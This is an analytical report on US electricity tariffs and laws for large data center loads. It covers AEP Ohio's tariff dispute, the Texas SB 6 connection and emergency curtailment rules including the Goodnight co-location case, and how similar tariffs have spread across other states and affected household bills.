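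OMA's president, Ryan Augsburger, said that the 30,000 MW had always been a speculative claim to the media and that AEP had never used it to plan the grid, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*. On this view, most of the 24,000 MW fall was demand that had never existed, so the tariff could not have removed it.

The evidence partly supports each side. AEP Ohio cited the 30,000 MW in its application to the commission, not only to the media. But during the case it conceded that this demand might never arrive, and said the tariff's purpose was to find out how much would. Both sides therefore accept that many of the requests were unreliable. They disagree about whether AEP Ohio should have used them to justify stricter terms.

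OMA's complaint about forecasts is stronger. AEP, the parent company of AEP Ohio, told PJM in a presentation, *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), that it counted new demand only after a customer had signed an agreement. It made an exception for 13,000 MW of study requests in Ohio, whose developers had paid a fee but signed nothing, and added 85% of that demand, or 11,100 MW, to its long-term forecast. The same method would give only about 4,800 MW for the contracts that customers later signed, about 6,300 MW less. Such differences matter to households because PJM uses forecasts to decide how much generating capacity customers must pay for in advance.

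AEP Ohio told the commission that PJM would now plan with the smaller figure. Comparing AEP's later forecasts with the signed contracts would show whether AEP had made that correction. An independent reviewer would need to follow each project that left the queue to distinguish between the two readings of the original requests. If most had no land or customer, or duplicated requests elsewhere, AEP Ohio's original figure was inflated. If projects had land and a customer but refused the contract, that would suggest a third explanation, that the terms drove away real demand. The evidence for this would be stronger if the same companies then built in other states or generated their own power.

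Even at the smaller figure, AEP Ohio has a great deal to build. It had signed contracts for 12,219 MW of data centers before the tariff, which brings the total to 17,861 MW. The Marietta Times reported that peak demand from all the utility's customers has been 8,000 to 10,500 MW in recent years. About 68% of the contracted data center capacity predates the tariff and is not subject to its stricter minimum, so the tariff protects other customers mainly against later projects.

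### Whether the terms match the cost

Opponents argued that AEP Ohio had never calculated what data centers cost to serve or shown why 85% was the right minimum. One company complained that the only study results AEP Ohio produced were a one-page summary of three demand scenarios. An expert for the Data Center Coalition estimated that 6,407 MW of data centers with a 60% minimum would pay about $2.1 billion over eight years in today's money, compared with $1.2 billion for one new high-voltage line over 40 years. He concluded that a minimum below 85% would be enough.

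AEP Ohio answered that central Ohio might need three lines, and the expert agreed that this would change his result. At the same price per line, three lines would cost $3.6 billion, while raising his minimum from 60% to 85% would bring in only about $3 billion over the same eight years. This estimate is rough because data centers may use more than their minimum and stay longer, but it suggests that the right percentage depends heavily on how much AEP Ohio has to build. The commission's stated reason was that other customers might pay for underused equipment, which is a real risk, but that reason included no estimate of the risk's size.

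Prabhakar argues that the tariff is inefficient because it will push data centers to other states or to their own power plants, leaving fewer customers to pay for the grid. Economists often recommend recovering fixed costs from the customers least likely to change their behavior, and data centers can move more easily than households. But that rule would place more of the cost on households because they are less able to leave, which is what the commission wanted to prevent.

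His figures also make the tariff look less decisive than he claims. He puts the cost of electricity from large gas plants at $39 to $56 per megawatt-hour and from small on-site turbines at $67 to $112, a gap of at least $11. In the example above, the new terms add about $5 per megawatt-hour compared with the old 60% minimum, excluding collateral. They add almost nothing for a data center that uses the capacity it reserved. A long wait for a connection seems a stronger reason to generate power on site than the minimum bill.

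### Whether the utility profits

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association also contends that minimum charges enrich the utility. Its *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) quotes AEP telling investors that contractual minimums were raising its revenue. But the full quotation includes the words "predominantly in Indiana", and Ohio's tariff had been in force for only a few weeks, so the quotation is weak evidence about Ohio.

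AEP Ohio also may not be able to keep the extra money. It collects the transmission charge through a rider subject to reconciliation and refunds. Under the settlement, it must propose a way to return exit fees and forfeited collateral to customers within six months of receiving them. Google made a better version of the objection, telling the commission that utilities earn a return on what they build and so have less reason to look for cheaper alternatives. The October 10 settlement asked for an investigation of such alternatives, but the settlement that the commission adopted did not.

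### Whether data centers are a class of their own

Ohio bans undue discrimination in service supplied "under substantially the same circumstances and conditions". Data center companies cited a 1979 ruling in which the Ohio Supreme Court required "actual and measurable differences" between customers, and said that AEP Ohio had measured none. A factory and a data center that each reserve 100 MW use the same kind of lines, but the factory must pay for at least about 60 MW and the data center for at least 82.5 MW.

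AEP Ohio replied that it already has separate rates or programs for schools, county fairs and automakers, and that data centers bring a different kind of risk. Factories belong to many industries, so one industry may decline while another grows, but a downturn in computing could leave many data centers underused at once. The commission accepted the argument about risk. The group of industrial power users added that a data center that forecast its demand accurately would pay the same rates as any comparable customer.

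That last point answers the complaint about price better than the complaint about terms. A smaller company with an accurate forecast must still provide collateral and sign a 12-year contract, and new data centers at transmission voltage now also pay a $20,000 monthly charge that factories do not. The argument about shared risk is more persuasive, though evidence from an earlier downturn would strengthen it. It also has no obvious limit, since other industries can decline all at once too. OMA raised this concern in its appeal, asking which type of business would be "next on the utility's chopping block."

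### The appeal and the statewide bill

OMA's energy group appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court on November 3, 2025. It argues that the tariff discriminates unlawfully, that AEP Ohio began the halt without approval, and that the commission relied on speculation about future demand. The appeal was still pending in March 2026, when Prabhakar urged the court to reverse the tariff. When AEP Ohio reissued the terms on August 28, 2026, it cited only commission orders for the changes, which suggests the court had not overturned the terms by then.

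The terms bind only AEP Ohio's customers. *AEP Ohio Data Center Tariff*, an unsigned web guide, mentions a House Bill 706 of March 2026 that would extend similar terms statewide. But the guide gives the wrong case number for the tariff, and the bill's contents and progress are unconfirmed. A data center elsewhere in Ohio therefore cannot be sure whether it will face similar terms during a 12-year contract.

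## Texas Senate Bill 6: entry costs and emergency cut-offs, June 2025 to September 2026

Texas, by contrast, put its terms for large loads into state law, so they apply across the ERCOT grid whichever utility a developer approaches. The final version of the law, *S.B. No. 6* (SB 6), passed the Senate 31-0 and the House 103-25, and took effect on June 20, 2025.

SB 6 requires developers to provide money and information before they connect, and it lets ERCOT have their data centers cut off in an emergency. It does not set a minimum bill or a minimum contract length, the terms that had the most effect in Ohio. The legislature left most of the amounts and deadlines to the state's utility commission, the PUCT, which set them in two rules. Rule 25.194 covers new connections, and rule 25.205 covers data centers that share a connection with an existing power plant.

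### What a developer must provide

The entry terms apply to any customer that asks for a new or larger connection if total demand at the site would exceed 75 MW. The PUCT may lower that threshold but not raise it. A 60 MW data center that wants to grow to 80 MW therefore falls under the law.

The developer of a 100 MW project must first show that it controls the site, through ownership, a lease or another legal interest that the PUCT accepts. It pays its utility a flat fee of at least $100,000 for an initial screening study, and a further fee if it later requests more capacity. If the study costs less than the fee, the utility credits the difference toward the developer's later obligations at the same site.

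The developer must also make a financial commitment toward the transmission equipment it will need. The PUCT can accept a security deposit for each megawatt, a payment toward construction, or an agreement to pay for major equipment early. The utility refunds the deposit, minus any debts, as the data center reaches its planned demand and keeps operating. It also owes a full or partial refund if the developer withdraws or another customer takes over the capacity. The Texas deposit mainly protects the utility during construction, whereas AEP Ohio's collateral protects the utility against years of unpaid minimum charges.

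Every large load must also contribute to its utility's cost of connecting it. SB 6 does not set the share, and the requirement applies only to agreements signed since the law took effect. City-owned utilities and electric cooperatives can add their own requirements, which the PUCT cannot limit.

The developer also has to disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that, if approved, would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. It can leave out or anonymize commercially sensitive details, and the utility may share the disclosure only with the PUCT and ERCOT. This is still better than having each utility ask its own applicants about duplicates, because ERCOT can compare disclosures from different utilities. But the duty covers only requests in Texas, so a developer choosing between Dallas and Columbus does not have to disclose its Columbus request.

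A second disclosure covers backup generators, which matter in an emergency. ERCOT can see everything utilities collect under these standards, but state law keeps customer-specific information confidential, so outside researchers cannot use the disclosures to count duplicate projects in Texas.

### The connection rule of September 2026

In January 2026, the PUCT held a day-long workshop on the entry terms with utilities, ERCOT, developers and trade associations (Suazo and Lahoti, 2026, *PUCT Signals Major Changes Ahead for Large Load Interconnection in Texas*). On March 12 it voted to publish a draft of rule 25.194. The draft would have required a developer to pay the full cost of its direct connection and post security for wider upgrades (Boldt, 2026, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*).

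Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections* (2026) puts the security at $50,000 per MW. The draft also included a non-refundable fee, which Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) puts at $50,000 per MW. At those rates, the 100 MW project would have paid a $5 million fee and deposited another $5 million as security, which it might have recovered.

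Commissioners debated the proposal in April, when they were trying to connect new demand without raising other customers' costs or endangering reliability, according to Webb (2026), in *Texas debates grid rule changes to connect data centers*. The version they adopted on September 18, 2026, was softer. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reported that they had dropped the non-refundable fee and extended the deadlines for starting to use power. Novaknown describes the main changes:

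| Term | March 2026 proposal | September 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Initial study fee | Varies with project size | $100,000 for every project |
| Non-refundable fee | $50,000 per MW | None |
| Delay before the utility must report unused capacity to ERCOT | 6 months past a milestone | 24 months behind the overall schedule |
| Security after that report | Customer gets back 20%; the rest covers debts, and any surplus reduces the utility's rate base | Utility settles debts and returns the whole balance within 60 days |

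The rate base is the investment on which a utility earns a return, so reducing it lowers other customers' bills. Suppose the developer of the 100 MW project has posted $5 million, falls far behind schedule and owes the utility $1 million. Under the March draft, the utility would have kept $1 million to settle the debt, used $3 million to reduce its rate base and returned $1 million to the developer. Under the adopted rule, the utility keeps $1 million for the debt and returns the other $4 million to the developer, so other customers get nothing.

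Novaknown mentions security in the adopted rule but gives no rate, so it is unclear whether the rule kept the $50,000 per MW. If it did, the deposit for this project would be about an eighth of the $38.4 million in collateral that AEP Ohio would require for the same project.

The extra time could matter more than the money. If the project was due to start using power in January 2028 and never did, the draft would have required a report to ERCOT in the second half of that year. Under the adopted rule, the utility does not have to report the project until January 2030, and the developer can keep its reservation until then. Other projects may wait during those two years for capacity that nobody is using. But a real project can be late because a contractor or the utility is late, and a six-month limit would have penalized some of those projects too.

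Novaknown names no group that asked for the softer terms. It quotes the PUCT only on the study fee, which commissioners said they might update once they had more data on study costs. The statute does partly support two of the changes. It calls for a "flat" study fee, which is hard to reconcile with a fee that rises with project size. It also requires the utility to refund security after settling debts. The words "in whole or in part" might have allowed the 20% refund, but the adopted version fits the text more naturally. The legislature also told the PUCT to support business development as well as limit stranded costs.

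Dropping the non-refundable fee is harder to explain from the law's text, which requires large loads to contribute to connection costs. The fee would have been one way to collect that contribution, and it would also have discouraged developers from requesting more capacity than they needed. A 1,000 MW campus now pays the same $100,000 study fee as a 75 MW data center, which is $100 per MW for the campus and $1,333 per MW for the data center.

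Even a small fee may remove many requests, as it seems to have done at AEP Ohio when developers also had to show a claim to their land. Texas requires both. But requests in Ohio fell sharply again when customers had to sign contracts with minimum charges, which SB 6 does not require.

### Four summer peaks and the cost of transmission

Without the non-refundable fee, more depends on how Texas divides the cost of its wider transmission network. The current method uses four coincident peaks, or 4CP. In each month from June to September, ERCOT identifies the 15-minute interval when total demand on the grid was highest. A utility's share of transmission costs depends on how much its customers were using in those four intervals. Large customers generally pay on the same basis:

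**annual transmission charge = rate per kW × average demand in the four peak intervals**

Suppose the rate is $60 per kW a year. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW pays $6 million. If it drops to 20 MW in all four intervals, it pays $1.2 million, although it uses the network just as heavily for the rest of the year. The intervals total one hour, but the customer cannot know in advance when they will occur, so in practice it has to reduce demand on many hot afternoons. If it misses one of the four peaks, its average rises to 40 MW and its bill to $2.4 million.

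The lines cost the same whether or not the data center reduces its demand, so the $4.8 million it saves is paid by customers who did not reduce theirs, including households that run air conditioning on the same afternoons.

A proposed alternative would use the highest interval of every month. If the data center still reduced its demand only in the four summer peaks, its average would be about 73 MW:

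**(4 × 20 MW + 8 × 100 MW) ÷ 12 ≈ 73.3 MW**

At the same rate, it would pay $4.4 million. To get back to $1.2 million, it would also have to predict the peaks in the other eight months, including mild months when many days have similar demand. The actual rate would be higher than $60 per kW, because the same total cost would be spread over the average demand at twelve monthly peaks, which is lower than the average at the four summer ones.

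The four-peak method is reasonable if engineers size the network for the hottest afternoons, because a customer that stays off the grid at those times reduces the need for new lines. That argument is weaker when a utility builds lines for a data center that runs all year. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) reported in a presentation that the grid's independent market monitor had recommended changing the method because the grid had evolved since Texas adopted it.

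SB 6 ordered the PUCT to review the method and consider alternatives, including several seasonal peaks and intervals of different lengths. The PUCT must also consider which part of the cost should be "nonbypassable", meaning that customers would owe it no matter when they used power. A large nonbypassable charge would have some of the same effect as Ohio's minimum bill. AEP Ohio addressed a similar problem more directly by barring new data centers from its program that bases charges on a single peak hour.

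The PUCT must amend its rules by December 31, 2026. Adoption of the twelve-peak method was unconfirmed in early December.

### How an emergency cut-off works

Utilities disconnect customers as a last resort when there is too little power to meet demand, because a large enough imbalance could black out the whole grid. ERCOT, which calls this firm load shed, ordered extensive cuts during the February 2021 winter storm. Utilities usually carry out these orders by switching off neighborhood circuits in turn. A large data center connects directly to high-voltage lines, so switching off a neighborhood circuit does not affect it.

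SB 6 fills that gap and adds an earlier stage at which ERCOT can call on backup generators. The sequence runs as follows:

1. Before a new data center connects, its utility prepares a protocol for cutting its demand and makes sure that the necessary equipment is in place. The data center also reports its backup generators if together they can supply at least half of its demand and cannot export power to the grid. The utility passes this information to ERCOT.
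2. As power becomes scarce, ERCOT can warn data centers with such generators that it may need them. ERCOT sets the threshold for this warning, which can come before or during a formal energy emergency alert.
3. ERCOT uses all the market services available to it, such as paid reserves, except those that keep the grid's frequency stable.
4. ERCOT may then direct the utility to require these data centers either to start their generators or to reduce demand.
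5. If ERCOT has to order firm load shed, the utility can cut the data center's demand under the protocol. It must confer with the customer as far as is feasible, so that the two can coordinate the shutdown.

In both step 4 and step 5, ERCOT makes the decision and the utility instructs the customer. Step 4 applies to sites above 75 MW that connected or expanded under the new standards and have enough backup generation. Step 5 has no 75 MW threshold. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* notes that it covers all non-critical loads that take power at transmission voltage and connected after December 31, 2025. The exceptions are critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas* describes the duty as applying to new large-load customers, which is narrower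 than the statute.

Under the new load-shed protocol, a Texas data center that opened in 2026 can lose its power in an emergency, while one that opened in 2024 is not covered, however large it is.

The backup requirement applies only above a threshold, so a 100 MW data center with 60 MW of generators is subject to step 4, but one with 45 MW is not. A developer could in principle avoid the duty by installing slightly less backup, but the data center would then have less protection if the utility cut its power in step 5. ERCOT cannot use the law to override pollution limits. If a data center's permit does not let it run diesel generators at that moment, it has to reduce demand instead.

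SB 6 provides no payment for either kind of mandatory cut. It also sets no maximum number of hours and no order in which utilities must cut data centers and households. A utility could still cut neighborhoods first, although the new equipment lets it cut data centers instead, which it often could not do before.

When customers lose power or switch to their own generators, demand on the grid falls, which could lower wholesale prices just when electricity is scarcest. SB 6 therefore requires ERCOT to treat a backup order as firm load shed in its price adjustments, so that prices still reflect the shortage and give power plants a strong reason to run.

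### Paid reductions

When Governor Greg Abbott signed SB 6, Utility Dive reported that the law paired mandatory curtailment with a voluntary program. ERCOT competitively selects large loads and pays them to reduce their demand before an expected emergency. It must give them at least 24 hours' notice. Participants must then stay off until the emergency alert ends or ERCOT can safely bring them back.

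| | Backup order | Firm load shed | Paid program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with backup for at least half of their demand | Non-critical transmission-voltage customers connected after 2025 | Customers of at least 75 MW that ERCOT selects |
| Trigger | ERCOT has used its available market services | ERCOT orders firm load shed | ERCOT expects an emergency |
| Notice | "Reasonable" | No minimum; utility confers if feasible | At least 24 hours |
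| Can the customer decline? | No, but it can choose between generators and lower demand | No | Yes, by not joining |
| Payment under SB 6 | None | None | Yes |

ERCOT must exclude any customer that already reduces demand when wholesale prices are high, or that sells ERCOT another reliability service. Without this restriction, ERCOT might pay a customer for a reduction the customer would have made anyway. The exclusion could rule out some of the customers with the most practice at reducing demand, since prices are often high before an emergency.

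A data center that joins the paid program remains subject to the mandatory duties. Joining may still help it, because a paid shutdown with a day's notice is easier to plan than an unpaid one during load shed. SB 6 imposes the mandatory duties regardless of how easily data centers can reduce demand.

### Data centers beside existing power plants

A developer can also avoid part of the wait for new transmission lines through co-location, which means building a data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly, behind the same grid connection. Under a net metering arrangement, the meter at that connection records only the difference between the plant's output and the data center's use. If a 300 MW plant supplies a 200 MW data center, the rest of the grid receives 100 MW.

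Other customers may have relied on the missing 200 MW, so the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill describes the review as covering an existing generator's "removal of megawatts" from the ERCOT market. SB 6 requires approval before a new large load can enter such an arrangement with a plant that was registered as a stand-alone generator on September 1, 2025. It exempts new power plants, plants registered from the start with a data center beside them, and plants in which the data center's parent company already held a majority interest at the start of 2025.

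These exemptions favor developers that add generation over those that draw on the existing supply. A group representing city-owned utilities asked the PUCT to review every net metering arrangement, but the PUCT declined, according to the Texas Register (2026), the state's official journal of new rules. The journal published rule 25.205 in April 2026.

The two companies first apply jointly to the PUCT. ERCOT then has 120 days to study the effect on the grid, and the PUCT has another 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or set conditions. If the PUCT misses its deadline, the arrangement counts as approved. The local utility can object for reasonable cause, but households and rival generators cannot be parties to the proceeding.

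The 180-day total is less certain than it looks because ERCOT's 120 days begin only after the data center has completed its interconnection study and ERCOT has everything it considers necessary. A solar and storage association wanted to remove that discretion, but the PUCT refused, noting how little time ERCOT had for a technical study. The PUCT also declined to set a deadline for the earlier interconnection studies because ERCOT was developing a joint "batch" process. It approved the rules for that process in June 2026 (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*).

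The utility CenterPoint asked the PUCT to make applicants file testimony supporting their applications. The power producer Vistra objected that this would delay projects for no benefit. The PUCT added the requirement to the rule, reasoning that its decisions had to rest on evidence and that applicants carried the burden of proof.

Approval comes with standard conditions, which White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) summarizes. The data center must be able to cut all its demand within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. It cannot join any paid program for reducing demand or offer power from elsewhere in place of its own reduction.

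The companies may also have to pay for a transmission line if the arrangement leaves it carrying at least 25% less power than expected. For a line expected to carry 200 MW, they could become liable once the flow fell to 150 MW. A group of power producers wanted a 75% threshold, which would have required the flow to fall to 50 MW. The PUCT kept 25% because it thought other customers should not pay for a line that no longer consistently served its intended purpose.

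### The Goodnight order

The PUCT tested these conditions in Docket 59220, the case of the 265.5 MW Goodnight wind farm in Armstrong County. In January 2026 the wind farm's owner and the data center developer Crusoe, in partnership with Google, asked to connect a 260 MW AI data center, Crusoe Load Two, behind the wind farm's meter. An approved arrangement there already included another data center, the 265 MW Crusoe Load One. In April the PUCT had ordered Load One to be ready to curtail 265.5 MW within 30 minutes.

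ERCOT recommended approving Load Two if it could also shut down completely. The two data centers would then have to curtail a combined 525.5 MW, about twice what the wind farm can produce.

The companies called this double-counting. They argued that the law exists to replace generation that co-location takes from the grid, and that co-location at the wind farm could never take more than 265.5 MW, which Load One's obligation already covered. They also complained that ERCOT had not considered whether Load One would already be off, or what was happening behind the meter at the time.

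On July 24, 2026, the PUCT sided with ERCOT. If only Load One shut down, it reasoned, Load Two would use the wind power itself and little or none would reach the grid. The effect is clear from the net flow at the shared connection when the wind farm is producing 100 MW and when it is producing its maximum:

| Wind output | Both data centers run | Only Load One shuts down | Both shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
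| 100 MW | Site draws 425 MW | Site draws 160 MW | Site supplies 100 MW |
| 265.5 MW | Site draws 259.5 MW | Site supplies 5.5 MW | Site supplies 265.5 MW |

Shutting down Load Two as well gives the grid another 260 MW, regardless of wind output. The companies' proposed limit would have prevented ERCOT from making that cut, so a generator's capacity does not cap how much of the demand behind it ERCOT can cut.

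But this arithmetic does not fully answer the companies' argument. If Load Two were across the road with its own grid connection, the wind farm at full output would supply 265.5 MW and the data center would draw 260 MW, leaving the grid with the same 5.5 MW. But the data center would then have only the ordinary emergency duties, without the 30-minute condition. The order therefore goes beyond replacing lost generation, because it makes a co-located data center easier to cut off than an otherwise identical one with its own grid connection.

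ERCOT mainly argued that developers could exploit a cap. If a company put a 500 MW data center beside a 10 MW generator, ERCOT could cut only 10 MW under the co-location condition. ERCOT warned that it would be unable to curtail most of the demand in such projects, at a time when it had applications for more than 233,000 MW. That warning seems somewhat overstated, because a new data center would presumably still be subject to firm load shed. But load shed is a last resort, and the 30-minute condition lets ERCOT act earlier in an emergency.

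Crusoe also argued that 30-minute shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The PUCT treated this as a commercial risk that Crusoe had accepted in exchange for faster grid access. Crusoe could have sought an ordinary connection with milder emergency terms, but would have expected to wait longer.

The companies won one small concession, which requires ERCOT to give 60 minutes' notice when practicable. The PUCT kept the ban on their joining paid programs. Ensign Infrastructure, which took over Load Two from Crusoe in March 2026, had argued that excluding data centers from these programs would favor power plants and deprive ERCOT of demand it could control. ERCOT found no underused transmission lines in this case, so the companies owed nothing for them.

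Wilden (2026) suggested in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the order could become an early template for other large loads behind a generator's meter. The law firm White & Case expects some developers to look for alternatives, such as limiting how much a site can draw from the grid or having no grid connection. The wider Goodnight project already has 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction. White & Case also notes that future cases involving nuclear plants will show whether the PUCT applies the same terms to every kind of generator.

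Crusoe's transfer of Load Two to Ensign, a company created for the project, kept the case's legal and financial risks off Crusoe's balance sheet. The PUCT attached its conditions to the wind farm and the data center, so the transfer did not weaken them, and they bind any later owner. Between July 2029 and July 2031, Goodnight Wind and Ensign must ask the PUCT to decide whether to extend, change or lift the conditions.

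## The spread of large-load tariffs across the states, 2025 and 2026

American utilities won approval for 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the seven years from 2018 to 2024, according to Lindemann and Haynes's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026). Their database covers 36 states. Unlike the Texas law, which applies across a whole grid, a tariff normally binds only one utility's customers, so a developer can face different terms in neighboring service areas.

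### What the tariffs have in common

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle first compared these tariffs in January 2025, in the Department of Energy's *Electricity Rate Designs for Large Loads* (2025). For their 2026 update, they sorted the terms in a sample of 55 tariffs and similar frameworks into established practices, emerging ones and ones that are becoming less common. They looked for 18 elements and classed eight as established, according to Martucci (2026), *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*.

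Large-load tariffs now routinely require minimum demand charges, minimum contract lengths and collateral. Newer ones also tend to include paid studies, a schedule for reaching full demand, exit fees, and "hold-harmless" tests, in which the utility must show that existing customers are not subsidizing the new one. AEP Ohio's tariff has most of these features.

Minimum contract length shows the largest measured change, with a median of 12 years among tariffs that utilities have proposed since 2025, compared with five years among earlier ones. The size threshold at which a tariff applies ranges from 0.3 MW to 150 MW, and Martucci reports that the average has risen since early 2025. A higher threshold spares mid-sized customers the paperwork, but it also lets a 40 MW data center avoid terms that would apply under a 25 MW threshold.

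The 12-year figure includes proposals, which commissions can soften before adopting them, as the PUCT did with its connection rule in Texas. The sample behind it is small compared with the 264 filings that Halcyon, a company that tracks energy regulation, had counted by mid-August 2026. Utilities also start counting the years at different points. RMI found that 22 of the 65 tariffs in an earlier version of Halcyon's tracker specified a ramp-up period, usually of four or five years, and that in some of these, the minimum term began only after the ramp-up.

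### Six sets of terms

The table compares AEP Ohio's terms with five other sets.

| Where | Status | Customers covered | Minimum contract | Minimum demand charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power | Approved February 2025 | 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW across several | 12 years after a ramp-up of up to 5 | 80% of contract capacity |
| Oregon | Law passed in 2025 | Data centers above 20 MW served by investor-owned utilities | 10 years | Share left to the commission |
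| AEP Ohio | Approved July 2025 | Data centers above 25 MW | 8 years after a ramp-up of up to 4 | Up to 85% |
| Dominion, Virginia | Approved November 2025, from January 2027 | 25 MW and above, with steady use | 14 years, including a ramp-up of up to 4 | 85% for wires, 60% for generation |
| Duke Energy Florida | Before the commission in November 2026 | 50 MW at one site | Minimum term in the customer agreement | Minimum monthly bill |
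| Duke, North Carolina | Approved November 2026 | Data centers above 50 MW | 15 years above 100 MW | 75% |

The Indiana thresholds come from *Large Load Customer Treatment*, a review of recent state action. The contract term is 12 years in the Indiana tariff and eight in AEP Ohio's, but with the ramp-up included, a customer can be under contract for 17 years in Indiana and 12 with AEP Ohio. Dominion's 14-year term already includes the ramp-up.

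The minimum charges at AEP Ohio and Dominion use similar percentages but cover different things. AEP Ohio delivers power but doesn't own power plants, so its minimum covers transmission and little else. Dominion does own plants, and its tariff also sets a minimum for generation. A Virginia data center that reserves 100 MW and draws 40 MW will pay for 85 MW of delivery capacity and 60 MW of generation. The generation minimum protects other customers if Dominion builds a gas plant for data centers that turn out to need less power, a risk that AEP Ohio's tariff does not address.

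The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility that supplies most of Tennessee and parts of neighboring states, has also adopted a large-load tariff. *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026) reported one agreement under the tariff in November. TVA's board sets its rates, so TVA can attach conditions to power service without a state commission's approval.

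### Classes, contracts, upfront payments and new generation

Regulators divide a utility's costs among classes of customers before they set rates. Suppose ordinary businesses use 1,000 MW, data centers in the same class add 500 MW, and the utility spends an extra $60 million a year to serve the data centers. If the regulator assigns that cost to the whole class and spreads it by demand, the data centers pay $20 million and the other businesses pay $40 million. If the data centers had their own class, they could owe the full $60 million. Oregon's law and Virginia's order create such a class. Dominion had proposed Virginia's class along with a new rate schedule, GS-5, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff Presentation* (2025).

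A separate class shows how costs are divided, but the regulator still has to decide how much of the cost of a shared line or power plant each class pays. Oregon's law also excludes cooperatives and publicly owned utilities, including the cooperative that supplies Amazon's campuses in the east of the state.

Duke Energy Florida would require a large customer to pay 100% of the estimated cost of extending service before construction starts, according to an October staff memo from the Florida Public Service Commission (2026). The customer would also provide security and pay a non-refundable fee for its effect on the wider system, the kind of fee that Texas dropped. Upfront payment is simpler than a minimum bill because the utility doesn't have to collect the money over 12 years. It also weakens one incentive that Google complained about in Ohio, since a utility generally earns no return on equipment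 that a customer has paid for. But the upfront payment covers only the extension, and Duke's large customers would pay the same rates as other big businesses until the company's next rate case. Its current rate settlement runs through 2027.

Florida's legislature also declared in Senate Bill 484, in force since July 2026, that a customer with a uniquely large load at one site "imposes a disproportionate risk on the other ratepayers" of the state. The law directs the commission to reduce that risk as far as possible and to prevent cost shifting. A Florida utility can therefore cite the statute on a point that took up much of the Ohio case, where AEP Ohio had to persuade its commission that data centers are different from other customers. AEP Ohio's opponents are still contesting that point in court.

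Disputes about whether particular terms are strict enough continued after the statute passed. The state's consumer advocate and the group Florida Rising asked the commission to dismiss Duke's petition, arguing that it fell short of SB 484. The commission refused in July and held a hearing in August. Its staff then recommended several changes, including to the security requirement, before a decision scheduled for November 3.

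North Carolina's commission combined several of these approaches. Under its orders of November 16, 2026, Duke's data center customers must contribute to the cost of equipment built for them and provide letters of credit for transmission upgrades, according to EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026). They must also post security for a stranded-generation charge, which they may owe when a contract ends. The commission has not yet decided how to calculate that charge or how to assign some transmission costs. Duke had signed agreements for 7.8 GW by early November, so the formula for the charge could matter more to households than whether the minimum is 75% or 80%.

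Other utilities negotiate a special contract with one customer and ask the regulator to approve it. Indiana's commission ruled in June 2026 on such a contract involving the utility NIPSCO and GenCo, an affiliate it set up to build generation for data centers. The arrangement is meant to keep the cost of new plants in GenCo and out of households' rates. It resembles Ireland's requirement that data centers bring their own power supply, except that the parties agree to it case by case. A contract can suit an unusual project better than a tariff, but other customers may find it much harder to check.

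### How new customers can lower rates

Data center companies argue that they lower other customers' bills by buying so much electricity. Most of a grid's costs, such as the cost of its power lines, stay the same however much electricity people use. If a new customer pays more than it adds to the grid's costs, the difference goes toward expenses that existing customers would otherwise cover.

**average rate = (existing costs + added costs) ÷ (existing sales + added sales)**

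Suppose a utility spends $1.4 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, an average cost of 14 cents per kWh. New data centers then buy another 2 million megawatt-hours a year. The average falls to 13.3 cents if serving them adds $200 million a year, and rises to 15 cents if it adds $400 million. At $280 million the average stays the same, because the new electricity also costs 14 cents per kWh.

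*Flexible Interconnections for Large Loads* (Lam, 2026), presented in June, includes a Brattle example with the same starting rate. A utility with a peak of 3,000 MW adds 1,000 MW, half of it from large customers such as data centers. If the utility meets all the new demand with conventional investment, rates rise by 1.4%, or about $2 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh. Rates fall by 3.4%, or almost $5 a month, if the utility makes better use of its existing grid, with half of the large customers' demand flexible and 500 MW of small resources such as batteries added. The example is illustrative, but it suggests that the disagreement should be about how much the utility must build, because that can decide whether the same demand raises or lowers bills.

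Even when average costs fall, the utility may keep the savings for a time. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, argues that some utilities combine current costs with older, lower sales figures when they ask for new rates. In the $200 million case above, a utility that divided its new costs of $1.6 billion by its old sales would charge 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would then sell 12 million megawatt-hours and collect $1.92 billion, $320 million more than its costs, until the regulator next reset its rates. Burgess's article is an opinion piece in a trade publication, but a commission can easily check the arithmetic.

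### What has happened to bills so far

The most careful evidence on the companies' side comes from EPRI, the power industry's research institute. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that each 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered average residential rates by about 0.4%, and that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average household's rate by about 6%.

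A simple comparison of states could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, which helps predict where data centers went but could not have been a response to today's electricity prices.

The method depends on the strong assumption that, after accounting for population and economic output, highway length is related to changes in power prices only through data centers. The model removes lasting differences between states, but its estimate of data centers' effect could still include the effect of another trend that happened to follow highway length. Highway length is also a fairly weak predictor by the usual statistical standard, although the study's test allows for this and still rejects an increase in rates.

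Simpler figures support the same conclusion. Virginia's data centers use more than 20% of the state's electricity, but its rates rose at about the average pace. California's residential rates rose by the largest percentage, largely because of wildfire costs, although the state added relatively few data centers.

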